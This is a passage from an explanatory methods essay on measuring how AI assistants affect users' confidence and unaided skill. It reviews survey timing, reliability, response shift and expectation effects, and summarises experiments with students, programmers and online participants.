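A user's self-efficacy for checking AI work can be higher or lower than their self-efficacy for working unaided. Nadia finds it slightly harder to check a ranking quickly than to produce one, perhaps because she has to follow somebody else's formulas. Another user might be unable to write the formulas but confident that they would notice if a discontinued product came out on top. Their checking score would be higher than their unaided score, and they might reasonably see themselves as a reviewer of the AI's work. A test would be needed to find out whether they would actually notice the error.

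All these differences are less precise than the subscores, because each contains the random error of two measurements. If two subscores have the same spread and the same reliability R (the share of their variation that is not random error), and they correlate at r, the reliability of the difference is

(R − r) / (1 − r).

If each subscore has a reliability of 0.80 and the two correlate at 0.53, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.57. The 0.53 is the higher of the two correlations that Thatcher and colleagues found between self-efficacy for working alone and for working with a helper. A reliability of 0.57 may be good enough for comparing the averages of two large groups. For one person, a 10-point gap between four-item subscores could easily be noise, so the evaluator should look at the individual ratings before drawing any conclusion from it.

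## Measuring how self-efficacy changes during and after AI use

Nadia's twelve ratings measure her confidence at one moment. An evaluator has to collect ratings more than once to learn whether an assistant is changing that confidence, and what the evaluator can conclude depends on when the ratings are collected.

### When to ask

A single rating taken after AI use is easy to collect but hard to interpret. The Star's *Office workers who rely on AI jeopardise self-belief and originality* (2026) describes a Middlesex University survey of 1,923 people in Canada and the US. Six in ten said that AI had done most of the thinking, and participants reported less confidence in their own reasoning. People who had challenged the AI's answers or added their own research felt more confident. Challenging the AI may have protected their confidence, or confident people may have been more willing to challenge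 it. The researchers describe the finding as a correlation, and it would be hard to show more than that without ratings from before the AI use.

| When to ask | What the answers can reveal | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Before any AI use | The starting point | Everything about change |
| At each turn (one request and the AI's reply) | When confidence moves, and around which kinds of request | Whether the movement lasts |
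| Straight after the session | The total change, if there is an earlier rating | Whether the change survives the return to ordinary work |
| After a return to unaided work | Whether doing the work alone restores confidence | Whether the confidence is justified |
| Months later | Slow gains or losses | What else changed in those months |

For the fourth row, it would be best to have users rate their self-efficacy twice, just before the unaided task and just after it. The first rating shows their self-efficacy after using AI, and the second shows how it changes once they have tried the task alone. The items about working without AI should keep the same wording each time, and a comparison group that works without AI should answer them on the same schedule.

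### Rating confidence at every turn

*Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of confidence during AI use. The study analysed the sessions of 302 native English speakers who had used a language model within the past month. Each had 30 minutes to write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words on a topic from an American school exam. Participants could use GPT-4.1 however they liked, through a chat window beside the text editor. Those who wrote the best tenth of the essays earned double pay.

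Before they could send another request, participants rated from 1 to 7 how confident they felt at that moment about finishing the essay "on your own" and how much they trusted the AI to support them in the task. They answered similar questions before starting and rated their final turn before moving on. The phrase "on your own" makes the confidence question a measure of unaided self-efficacy, although a person could still wonder whether it includes the paragraphs the AI has already written.

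On average, self-efficacy fell by 0.115 points per turn and trust rose by 0.111. These changes are small. At that rate, self-efficacy would fall by about half a point over the 4.67 turns the average participant took. The fall was smaller among people who trusted the AI more. According to the statistical model, someone who rated their trust at 7 would lose about 0.08 points of self-efficacy per turn, compared with about 0.15 for someone who rated it at 5.

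Park and colleagues suggest that trust may act as a buffer. Alternatively, some participants may give high ratings to everything. Both questions appeared on the same screen, so these participants could easily have answered 7 to both throughout.

An average can fall steadily without telling us much about any one writer, whose answers also vary by chance. The researchers therefore calculated the minimal detectable change, the smallest change in one person's ratings that is unlikely to be measurement error. The usual formula, at 95% confidence, is

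minimal detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × SEM,

where SEM is the standard error of measurement, or the typical random error in a single rating. The √2 is there because a change involves the errors of two ratings. The thresholds came to 2.080 points for self-efficacy and 2.037 for trust. By this formula, the first corresponds to a random error of about 0.75 points in each self-efficacy rating.

People could answer only in whole numbers, so a change had to reach three points to exceed either threshold. Park and colleagues rounded down to two, because three points is a very large change on a seven-point scale. This is a reasonable compromise, though it means a little more noise gets counted as change. They then sorted participants by how their later ratings differed from the one they gave before starting.

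| Group | Pattern | Self-efficacy | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Never moved two points from the start and stayed there or came back | 56.6% | 76.5% |
| Decrease | Ended at least two points lower | 27.5% | 1.0% |
| Recovery | Fell at least two points, then ended within one point of the start | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| Increase | Ended at least two points higher | 4.0% | 15.6% |
| Reversion | Rose at least two points, then ended within one point of the start | 1.0% | 1.7% |

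More than half of the writers kept roughly the confidence they started with, while about a quarter lost a good deal of it. If ratings had been taken only before and after, the 33 people in the recovery group would have looked stable, because their confidence dipped and then recovered.

### What the writing study leaves open

Self-efficacy fell by two points or more for 83 people and rose by that much for 12. But the three largest groups started with an average of about 6 out of 7, and nobody who starts at 6 or 7 can rise by two points. Bandura wanted to avoid this ceiling problem by adding harder items. High first ratings also tend to be lower the second time by chance alone. These two effects probably don't explain the whole difference, since trust also started high and still rose on average. Still, they make the count of falls and rises a poor guide to how often AI lowers confidence.

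The first question also differed from the later ones. Before starting, people rated their confidence in completing "academic English writing tasks", but during the session they rated their confidence in completing "this writing task". A good writer might answer 7 to the general question and 5 after seeing an awkward topic, which would be enough to place them in the decrease group whatever the AI did. An evaluator could avoid this by showing people the essay topic first and asking about that essay from the beginning.

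A larger gap is that everyone had the AI. Writing an essay against the clock can be discouraging without any help at all. Suppose writers with an AI fell from 6.0 to 5.4 over half an hour, and a second group without one fell from 6.0 to 5.7. The effect of the AI would then be

(5.4 − 6.0) − (5.7 − 6.0) = −0.3,

or half of the fall that a study of the first group alone would report. If the second group fell to 5.2, the AI would actually have protected people's confidence. Park and colleagues can't tell these cases apart. Nor did they have participants write another essay without the AI, so it is unknown whether those who lost confidence had also lost any ability, or had only become more realistic.

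### Asking for edits or for feedback

The turn-by-turn ratings are more useful for studying what people were doing when their confidence changed. Park and colleagues sorted 1,410 requests by purpose. About 26% asked for a draft or outline and 22% for editing, while only 7% asked the AI to review the writer's own text. The rest sought ideas, information or something else.

People in the decrease group devoted a larger share of their requests to editing than people in the stable group. They more often went straight from asking for a draft to asking for edits, and from one edit to the next. Their essays also overlapped more with the AI's wording and ideas, and they felt less like the authors. People in the recovery group asked for review more often than those in the decrease group.

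Participants chose whether to ask for feedback or edits, so the results don't establish that asking for feedback protects a writer's confidence. It might, since a writer who gets feedback still has to make the revision and can take credit for it. But confidence may also influence the request. Someone who already feels that their essay is failing may hand it over for editing, while someone who feels better about it may ask for an opinion. The study's comparison of single turns fits this explanation too, because people tended to rate their self-efficacy lower around editing requests than around requests for review.

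People counted as recovering only if their ratings dipped and came back, which takes several turns, and each extra turn makes it more likely that random error alone produces a two-point dip. With only 33 people in the recovery group and 105 review requests in the whole study, the link between review and recovery is a hypothesis worth testing in an experiment that assigns some writers to an assistant that only comments and others to one that only edits, then compares their ratings.

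### After a return to unaided work

Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and two colleagues assigned people to different ways of using AI in an experiment published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. According to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, they recruited about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management, and gave them writing tasks resembling their daily work. One group did the first task without AI, another worked with an AI on their own ideas, and the third copied and pasted the AI's text. Everyone then did a second task without AI. After each task, participants rated their confidence in completing such a task without AI, among other things.

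After the first task, people who had copied rated their self-efficacy nearly 10% lower than people who had written by hand. They also found the work nearly 10% less meaningful and felt nearly 20% less ownership of the result. People who had worked with the AI on their own ideas gave much the same ratings as those who had written by hand.

The copying group's self-efficacy was still lower after the second task. This is a little surprising, because they had just completed a piece of writing by themselves, and Bandura expected that kind of success to strengthen self-efficacy most. Penn State takes the result as a sign that going back to manual work doesn't easily undo the loss. That goes too far for an experiment that took 20 to 30 minutes in all, since a week of ordinary writing might restore confidence even though one short task didn't.

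The 10% is also a difference between groups, and Penn State mentions ratings only after each task. The people who wrote by hand had just practised, so some of the gap could come from their confidence rising rather than the copiers' falling. A rating before the first task would separate the two. This is still stronger evidence about cause than the writing study provides, because the researchers decided who copied. It is less informative about people who choose to copy, who may be busy or not care about the task, and may not see the result as a reflection on themselves.

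Enjoyment and satisfaction moved the other way at first. After the first task, the copying group rated their enjoyment and their satisfaction with the result up to 29% higher than the group that wrote by hand. A company that asked staff only how they liked the tool would have concluded that copying was the better way to use it. When the copiers then had to write for themselves, these ratings dropped sharply, and their satisfaction with the result was 21% below that of people who had written by hand both times. People who had worked with the AI on their own ideas mostly avoided this drop.

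The drop might come more from contrast than from a loss of ability. Someone who has just produced a polished text with AI and almost no effort may be disappointed by the next text they write alone, even if it is as good as anything they wrote before. The same contrast could lower self-efficacy ratings, which is one reason to measure them again after a few days.

### Over months

Half-hour sessions can't show the slow loss of confidence that might come from giving up practice. Wen, Lei and Liu (2025), in *A One-Year Longitudinal Study Examining the Direct and Indirect Effects*, followed 1,108 employees recruited through six companies. In June 2024, they answered questions about their dependence on AI, such as whether they felt anxious when they couldn't use it. They rated their work self-efficacy that December and their work engagement the following June.

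Employees who depended more on AI in June tended to have lower self-efficacy in December. The standardised coefficient was −0.38 after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, industry, job level, amount of AI use and earlier engagement. On the questionnaire, which is scored from 6 to 30, an employee one standard deviation more dependent on AI than a similar colleague would score about 1.4 points lower.

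This is a correlation, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The study ran for a year but measured self-efficacy only once, so it can't show that anyone's self-efficacy changed. Employees who doubted themselves in December may have doubted themselves just as much in June, and relied on AI for that reason. Anxious people might also score high on dependence and low on self-efficacy without either causing the other, particularly because the dependence questions came from a smartphone addiction scale and cover distress.

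After controlling for dependence, the coefficient for the amount of AI use was slightly positive (0.06). The result therefore concerns people who feel unable to do without AI, and doesn't suggest that heavy users in general have low self-efficacy. The self-efficacy items came from the General Self-Efficacy Scale with "at work" added, so they would probably miss a loss of confidence in one task, such as writing reports.

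A stronger design would measure dependence and task-specific unaided self-efficacy in every survey. The evaluator could then check whether people who became more dependent between June and December lost confidence afterwards or beforehand. Wen and colleagues left out these repeated measurements to keep the surveys short and stop people dropping out. For an employer who already surveys staff twice a year, adding four items to each survey would be a small burden.

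### When people's standards change

Ratings from two dates may not be comparable, because using an AI can change what a person regards as good work, and so what a rating of 70 means. Howard (1980), in *Response-Shift Bias*, described this problem in programme evaluations that rely on self-reports. If a programme changes the standard people use to rate themselves, their ratings from before and after aren't on the same scale.

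Suppose Nadia rates herself at 65 for analysing spreadsheets, having never thought about duplicate records or inconsistent spellings. Over a month with an assistant, she learns to deal with some of these problems and sees how many more there are. She now rates herself at 60, even though she can do more than before.

Random assignment doesn't prevent response shift, as Howard pointed out. It makes the groups alike at the start, but only the group with the assistant sees the assistant's work and adopts a new standard. Response shift could therefore explain part of the fall in self-efficacy among Park's writers. After reading several fluent paragraphs by GPT-4.1, a writer may expect more of an essay and rate themselves lower even though their skill hasn't changed.

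The usual remedy is a retrospective pretest, also known as a then-test. As *Increased Effect Sizes in a Mindfulness- and Yoga-Based Intervention* explains, people first rate themselves as they are now, and immediately afterwards answer the same items again about how they were at the start. Both answers should then rest on the same standard. If Nadia, looking back, gives her earlier self 45, the calculation is:

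| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary change | 60 − 65 | −5 |
| Change by her present standard | 60 − 45 | +15 |
| Response shift | 65 − 45 | 20 |

The retrospective method is easy to apply to self-efficacy. In *Impact of a training program on hospital pharmacists' patient-centered communication attitudes*, pharmacists used it straight after a course to rate their confidence in ten communication tasks. *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest* found that the retrospective method agreed better with an objective measure of change than the ordinary method did.

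But retrospective ratings have their own errors. People forget how confident they were, and according to Global Family Research Project's *The Retrospective Pretest*, they may want to show that they have learned something. They can easily do this by rating their earlier confidence low. Kelly warns that lower starting scores aren't automatically more accurate, and that programme providers may welcome them because they make a programme look more effective.

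AI users could misremember their earlier ability in either direction. An employee who has read that chatbots make people dull might remember having been a better writer than they were, and one who loves the tool might remember having been worse. The then-test should therefore supplement, not replace, the rating from before the AI use. Howard and his colleagues first proposed it that way in 1979, according to Nimon, Zigarmi and Allen (2011). If the two methods disagree, the evaluator can check which one fits the change in unaided test scores.

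The difference between the methods is often small. *Assessment of two different types of bias affecting the results* compared them among medical students. The students remembered their earlier performance as worse than they had rated it at the time, but the effect size was below 0.2, and the methods' estimates of their gain differed by only 3.3% on average. Students who saw their "then" and "now" ratings side by side reported a slightly larger gain, perhaps because they wanted the difference to look right. Putting the two sets of questions on separate pages should reduce this bias.

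Better wording can prevent some of the shift. *An Empirical Evaluation Of The Retrospective Pretest* found less of it when the answer options had explicit descriptions. The spreadsheet items already contain a fixed standard, because a ranking of ten products is either correct or it isn't. "Write a good report" has no such standard, so each person supplies their own, which an AI can easily change. An evaluator could instead show people a sample report before every rating and ask how certain they are that they could write one at least as good without AI.

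### What people expect of the AI

Ratings can also change because of what people are told about a model. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people do three tasks with one of six models from the GPT and Claude families. Each person first saw a page introducing a model. A third saw the model they would actually use, another third saw a stronger one, and the rest saw a weaker one. Someone using GPT-3.5 might therefore believe they were using GPT-5.

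People who expected a stronger model rated it as more useful and intelligent before they used it. The difference narrowed after three tasks but didn't disappear. The quality of their work depended on which model they actually had, and how the model was described had no significant effect. Ratings of a tool may therefore partly reflect how it was described, even after people have used it.

Self-efficacy seems to have been less sensitive. Participants rated their confidence before and after each task, and the description did not significantly affect the change.

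| Task | Expected a stronger model | Accurate description | Expected a weaker model | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recreating a picture | −0.76 | −0.66 | −0.38 | 0.100 |
| Writing to an employer | +0.41 | +0.46 | +0.26 | 0.374 |
| Inventing funny acronyms | −0.08 | −0.18 | +0.26 | 0.052 |

The figures are average changes on a five-point scale. The task made far more difference than the description. In every group, confidence fell after the picture and rose after the letter. In the acronym task, people who had expected a weak model gained some confidence, while the others lost a little. This difference just missed the usual threshold for significance, but it could be a real effect of pleasant surprise, which a larger study might confirm.

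These ratings can't show whether expectations affect unaided self-efficacy, because all the items were about doing the task "using the chatbot" and so measured with-AI self-efficacy. The items after each task were also in the past tense, so, as with Song and colleagues' students, people may have reported how the task went rather than what they could do next. The change in self-efficacy correlated only weakly with the quality of the work, at 0.21.

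An even simpler experiment found that students expected to perform better when they believed AI was helping them. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) asked 28 students to click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse. In one round, the students knew the mouse was ordinary. In another, they falsely believed that AI was correcting their movements, and in a third, they falsely believed that AI was also using signals from a sensor on their hand.

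Before each round, students predicted how well they would do compared with the other rounds, from 1 (worse) to 7 (better). The average was 3.61 for the ordinary mouse, 5.57 for the first sham AI and 5.64 for the second. Their speed and accuracy hardly differed between rounds, and their ratings of how demanding the task was and how usable the mouse was didn't differ significantly. The comparative question may have somewhat exaggerated the gap in predictions, because anyone who rated the AI rounds as better almost had to rate the ordinary one as worse. The study didn't measure self-efficacy, though predicting one's own performance with a tool is close to it.

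Expectations are most likely to distort the with-AI ratings that people give before they have used an assistant, since those ratings can only come from its reputation and experience with other tools. If Nadia's company announces that the assistant will do her analyses for her, she might start at 95 and settle at 80, and the company would mistake this correction for a loss of confidence. Her unaided rating should be safer because it doesn't depend on the assistant's quality, but advertising the study as research on whether AI makes people dependent could influence that too.

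Morabito and colleagues recommend either hiding the model's identity or measuring what people expect of it. Hiding it works when an evaluator compares two assistants, provided that users can't recognise them by their style. Everyone should then see the same neutral description. When the comparison is between an assistant and no assistant, participants will know which they have, and von Felten and colleagues suggest placebo or active controls. A sham assistant is possible with a mouse but not with a chatbot, because users can see whether it has written the paragraph. An evaluator could instead give the comparison group a conventional tool, such as a searchable style guide, and introduce it with the same enthusiasm. Asking both groups one question before they start, about how much help they expect, would show whether the enthusiasm was equal.

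### When the questions affect the answers

Asking people every few minutes to rate their ability to work alone may make them think about it more. They might become uneasy about how much the AI is doing and take over more of the writing, or notice that they are stuck. The results may then not apply to ordinary users, who aren't asked about their confidence while they use AI.

Park and colleagues asked participants whether the ratings had influenced how they used the AI. About 77% said no, while 19% said the ratings distracted them or made them more mindful of their choices. The true effect could be larger, since people don't always notice such influences. The software also locked the essay until people had answered, which ensured complete data but interrupted the writing. Some people may have avoided the questions by using another chatbot in a separate window, which the researchers couldn't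 see.

The screen also showed people their previous rating, which helps them use the scale consistently and probably removes some random error. But it may also keep them close to their earlier answers, so that a real change appears late or looks smaller than it was. Or it may encourage them to move a point each time because they think they are expected to change their rating. An evaluator could test for these effects by hiding the previous rating from half of the participants.

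A study could test whether self-efficacy questions themselves affect what people do and how they rate themselves by randomly assigning participants to groups. One group would rate their self-efficacy at every turn, and another only at the beginning and end. If the two groups' final ratings and requests to the AI are similar, the extra questions had little effect. A third group could give only the final rating, since even one early question about working alone may influence later ratings and requests.

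Asking fewer and shorter questions would also help. The twelve-item spreadsheet scale would require 56 answers from someone who took as many turns as Park's average writer. Researchers should therefore use the full scale before and after the session, with a single unaided item in between, perhaps at two or three turns that the software picks at random. One item can show roughly when people lost confidence, though not at which level of difficulty. Park and colleagues also suggest inferring confidence from behaviour, such as pauses in typing, which would avoid the interruption. But a long pause could equally mean self-doubt or hard thinking, so researchers would first have to check such signals against ratings.

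## Testing what people can do once the AI is removed

If Nadia's self-efficacy for unaided work falls after a month with an assistant, she may have lost skill, or she may only be judging herself more strictly. An unaided test can help distinguish the two if the evaluator also knows what she could do before that month and how she would have done on the test if she had not used the assistant.

Researchers have recently given such tests to school pupils, university students, programmers and people recruited online. Access to AI lowered unaided scores in some experiments and raised them in others. The effect seems to depend largely on whether the AI does the part of the work that people need to practise.

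### From the baseline to the delayed test

Suppose Nadia's company wants to know whether new staff learn to rank products by profit while they have an AI assistant. Sixty people each start with a baseline test, ranking products from a few workbooks without AI. Without this test, if the AI group did worse at the end, the evaluator couldn't tell whether that group had started out weaker. Like a confidence scale, the baseline should include some hard tasks so that scores don't bunch at the top.

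The evaluator then randomly assigns half the staff to practise with the assistant and half without it, so that people don't sort themselves into groups by skill or interest.

The comparison group also shows how much people would have improved without AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a phase in which some of them could ask an AI for help. Between the first and last phases, people who had no AI improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute, while those who could get help cheaply improved by 1.32.

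During practice, both groups should do the same tasks for the same length of time. If people in the AI group could leave as soon as they finished, a low final score might only mean that they had practised less. An employer may want to know about that effect too, since an assistant that saves time also shortens practice, but how much people learn per hour is a separate question.

It can be hard to keep the comparison group from using AI, and such cheating can hide a real effect by making the two groups more alike. In the first pilot for Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), 35% of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway. Stricter instructions in a second pilot only reduced this to about 25%. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

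Next, the evaluator removes the assistant and supervises the test. Rismanchian and colleagues, whose work Fan cites, analysed 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their performance fell on supervised tests of what they had retained and rose on unsupervised ones. An evaluator who used only unsupervised tests would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion.

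An immediate test can mislead, as it did in the experiment on rereading and recall, so the evaluator also tests people a week or more later. Taking the first test may improve scores on the second, so the evaluator could give the first test to only half of each group and compare the two halves' scores on the delayed test.

A transfer test uses problems that differ from those in practice, such as ranking suppliers by the cost of returned goods. People who have only memorised the steps for one kind of workbook should do badly on it. Fan describes an experiment with 117 people, run by a team whose first author is also called Fan. ChatGPT improved the participants' essay scores but made no detectable difference to knowledge gained or to transfer.

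### Higher practice scores and lower exam scores

In one of the largest of these experiments, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*) gave nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics in autumn 2023. *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch* (Dolan, 2026) describes the four 90-minute sessions. In each one, a teacher explained a topic, pupils practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without laptops, books or notes. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

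During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes. A second group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers. The table compares both AI groups with the textbook group.

| | Practice score | Exam score | How pupils thought they had done |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower | Learned as much as the others |
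| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No detectable difference | Did significantly better |

The percentages are relative. If the textbook group averaged 30 points on the exam, for example, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 25.

Pupils in both AI groups overestimated their results. The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm to unaided competence, but not the overestimate. According to Knowledge at Wharton, even high-achieving students were too optimistic.

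GPT Tutor also produced no measurable gain, although its users did more than twice as well as the textbook group in practice.

Most GPT Base users asked for the answer. The answers were correct only 51% of the time, and pupils often copied the wrong ones. This complicates the comparison with GPT Tutor, because the researchers had given it the correct solutions and also told it to offer hints. GPT Tutor's users may have done better on the exam because they had to think, because they saw fewer mistakes, or both. Current models make far fewer errors in school mathematics, so wrong answers should do less harm today.

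### When the AI's answers are correct

Three experiments in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) suggest that the problem remains even when the AI's answers are correct. The researchers recruited 1,222 people online and randomly gave some of them a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solution to each practice problem and would provide it if they typed "answer?" After 10 to 15 minutes at most, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

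| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group / comparison group | Skipped: AI group / comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a baseline test | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably overestimates the loss. Liu and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the comparison group, but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, because the assistant could solve the problems for people who couldn't.

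If, without help, the AI group would have failed these checks at the same rate as the comparison group, about 44 people who would have failed stayed in the analysis. If those people solved 10% of the final problems, the rest of the AI group would have averaged about 72%, almost the same as the comparison group.

Liu and colleagues corrected this flaw in the second experiment by testing people on three easy fraction problems before anyone had AI. They excluded those who solved none, and the exclusion rates were then similar, at 11.7% and 12.9%. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar with solutions to the baseline problems and removed it when the other group lost the assistant, so that both groups saw their screen change. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the smaller figure is the better estimate for fractions.

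Skipped problems count as unsolved, so the gap could reflect people's unwillingness to try problems as well as their inability to solve them. In the second experiment, people in the AI group solved roughly 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% in the comparison group. Skipping therefore seems to explain only part of the difference. People might also persist more at work when the result matters to them.

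Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. Ordinary work may feel unusually slow after instant answers. People who never work alone may also not find out what they can do, which resembles Bandura's point about losing mastery experiences. The experiments didn't test either explanation or measure self-efficacy.

All the tests came immediately after practice, so the loss may have been brief. Evidence from longer delays is scarce. Fan reports that Barcaui (2025) gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied with or without a chatbot. Those who had unrestricted use of the chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied without it.

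### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin tested whether working adults learn from code that an AI assistant writes for them. The participants had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, with or without a GPT-4o assistant that could write all the code, and then took a quiz without AI.

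The main experiment had 52 participants, 26 in each group. Fifty-three people finished it, but the researchers disqualified one. Only 51 screen recordings were available. Four pilot studies had another 186 participants in total.

The AI group did worse on the quiz. Anthropic, which supported the research, gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. But the paper reports a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group was only about two minutes faster, and this difference could easily be chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing requests.

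The largest gap was on debugging questions, in which people had to find and explain errors in code. Participants without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to resolve them alone, which may have taught them to debug. They also reported learning more than the AI group did, so people's beliefs about their learning differed in the same direction as their scores, unlike in the Turkish school.

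The quiz covered debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, but not writing code, so it doesn't show how much worse, if at all, the AI group would have been at writing a new Trio program. The groups also weren't perfectly matched. Six people in the comparison group and three in the AI group got full marks on a five-question test of related concepts they took beforehand. The difference is small, but it matters more with 26 people per group than it would with several hundred.

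### Experiments in which unaided scores rose

An ordinary chatbot can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates an unfamiliar subject (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR). After a short baseline test, students had 35 minutes to learn about it and write an essay. At each session, students in one of two computer labs, chosen at random, could use AI. Those in the other lab could still use Google, Wikipedia and the library's website.

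Everyone then answered five questions without help. About a week later, they answered ten questions and wrote another essay, again without AI. They hadn't known that more tests were coming, and only 5% said they had looked up anything about the subject in between.

| Unaided test | Comparison group's average | AI group's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 56.3% | 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) |
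| A week later | 50.0% | 3.9 percentage points (0.21 standard deviations) |

About half the advantage in points remained after a week. More of it remained when measured in standard deviations, apparently because scores were less spread out on the second test, which had twice as many questions. The later result was just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). The AI group's second essays were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations.

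Cheating may have inflated the immediate result. Students in the AI group were 9.6 percentage points more likely to report breaking the rules during the first test. When Contractor and Reyes excluded everyone who admitted it, the AI group's advantage fell from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. They found no rule-breaking in the second session, so the delayed test is cleaner evidence of learning, though its result is less certain.

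The two groups' opinions of their own knowledge hardly differed, either immediately or a week later. A questionnaire would therefore have missed the gain, just as it would have missed the loss in Turkey.

The Middlebury College students with access to AI may have learned more because they spent a smaller share of the 35 minutes writing and a larger share reading and searching, and the tests mostly covered facts and concepts they could learn by reading. In the Turkish school, pupils had the AI solve problems for them, and solving problems was what the exam required. If the Middlebury students had been tested on writing under time pressure, the AI might have looked less helpful, although their second essays show no sign of this.

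An AI can also leave the whole task to the learner and comment on the attempt. Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 968 people who practised communicating with empathy while an AI evaluated and guided them. Fan reports an improvement of 0.98 standard deviations on most of the qualities measured. A gain of that size would move someone from the middle of a normally distributed group to about the 84th percentile.

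That is far more than Contractor and Reyes found, but the two results aren't directly comparable. People rarely get detailed feedback on how they express empathy, so they may have gained more from it than students do from another source of facts. Feedback can also teach people what the assessors look for. That is useful to learn, but a test that rewards it might overstate how much better the conversations would feel to someone in distress.

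More effort from the learner isn't always better. In a semester-long experiment with 329 students, Alsaiari and colleagues found that direct feedback led to more revision than prompts that only asked students to reflect. Fan includes this in the evidence that an AI's design affects unaided competence. That seems to overstate the finding, because students revise during the task, and their revisions don't establish what they could do later.

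Studies of this kind do not usually find losses. Contractor and Reyes combined estimates from 14 other studies and found an average gain in test scores of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. But those studies used very different kinds of AI, from ordinary chatbots to specially designed tutors. Some compared the AI with active teaching and others with ordinary study. The average is also too high if researchers are more likely to publish gains. Fan cites a review of AI in mathematics education that found signs of substantial publication bias.

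### Why comparing styles of use can mislead

In several of these experiments, people who asked AI for explanations generally did better than those who asked for answers. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. Contractor and Reyes found that the benefit lasted among students who used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them.

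But participants chose how to use the AI, as in the turn-by-turn writing study, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more capable or more interested.

Liu and colleagues' own data show that this is a serious problem. In the same experiment, 37 people had access to the AI but said they didn't use it, and according to the records, 31 of them never sent it a message. This group solved 89% of the final problems, while the comparison group solved 77%. Nearly everyone in both groups had practised without AI, so using AI can't explain the difference. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because the difference is more than two and a half standard errors.

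People who turn down help are probably better at fractions than those who accept it. The groups did not differ significantly on the baseline test, but it had only three easy problems, so it couldn't show much about who would manage the harder ones. If stronger people declined the AI, those who asked it for answers were weaker than average to begin with, which would explain some of their low score.

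The groups can also be tiny. Shen and Tamkin sorted the programmers who had AI into six styles of use. Those who generated code and then asked questions to understand it had the highest average quiz score, 86%, but only two people used this style. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, 9% of AI users, about six or seven students, mainly had AI do the writing.

Wu and colleagues tried to influence people's use of AI by varying how many points they had to give up for its help. In each logic puzzle, people put six objects in order using five clues and earned one point for a correct solution. Two of the three groups could have the AI place a random object correctly, losing 0.1 points each time in one group and 0.18 in the other. The third group had no AI.

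The analysis covered 124 people. Those with cheap help asked for it an average of 6.67 times and those with expensive help 3.33 times, but individuals varied so much that the difference was not significant by the usual standard. After the AI was removed, both groups and a third that had never had AI were about equally accurate. The group that had cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that never had AI. But the group that had expensive help took only 87 seconds, so the results don't show that any access to AI slows people down.

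Wu and colleagues also found that people who had asked for help later placed 3.42 objects correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for everyone who hadn't. This comparison is much weaker because the group that hadn't asked combined the 42 people who had no AI with 33 who had it and never used it. People who found the puzzles difficult probably had more reason to ask.

The researchers then looked at how long people worked on each puzzle before requesting help. Those who spent a larger share of the time working alone tended to improve more, even after the researchers adjusted for initial ability. After the same adjustment, the number of requests was not associated with improvement. This supports the idea that trying first is better, but a baseline phase of about eight minutes measures ability imprecisely, so the adjustment may have been incomplete. Wu and colleagues describe the result as an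 association. To test whether trying first causes the improvement, they could make some people wait two minutes before asking for help and let others ask immediately.

The Turkish experiment is stronger evidence about design because pupils didn't choose between GPT Base and GPT Tutor. But Fan points out that the researchers controlled which interface pupils used, not how they thought while using it. One pupil can read hints passively, while another carefully studies a complete answer. A school can use the experiment to decide which of the two tools to install, but the experiment can't establish that independent thinking caused the difference.

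### Failing to learn a skill and losing one

A low unaided score after AI use may reflect less learning rather than a loss of skill. The programmers had never used Trio, so they had no skill with it to lose. The Turkish pupils who did worse on the exam had learned less from the lesson than their classmates, but they had not necessarily forgotten any mathematics.

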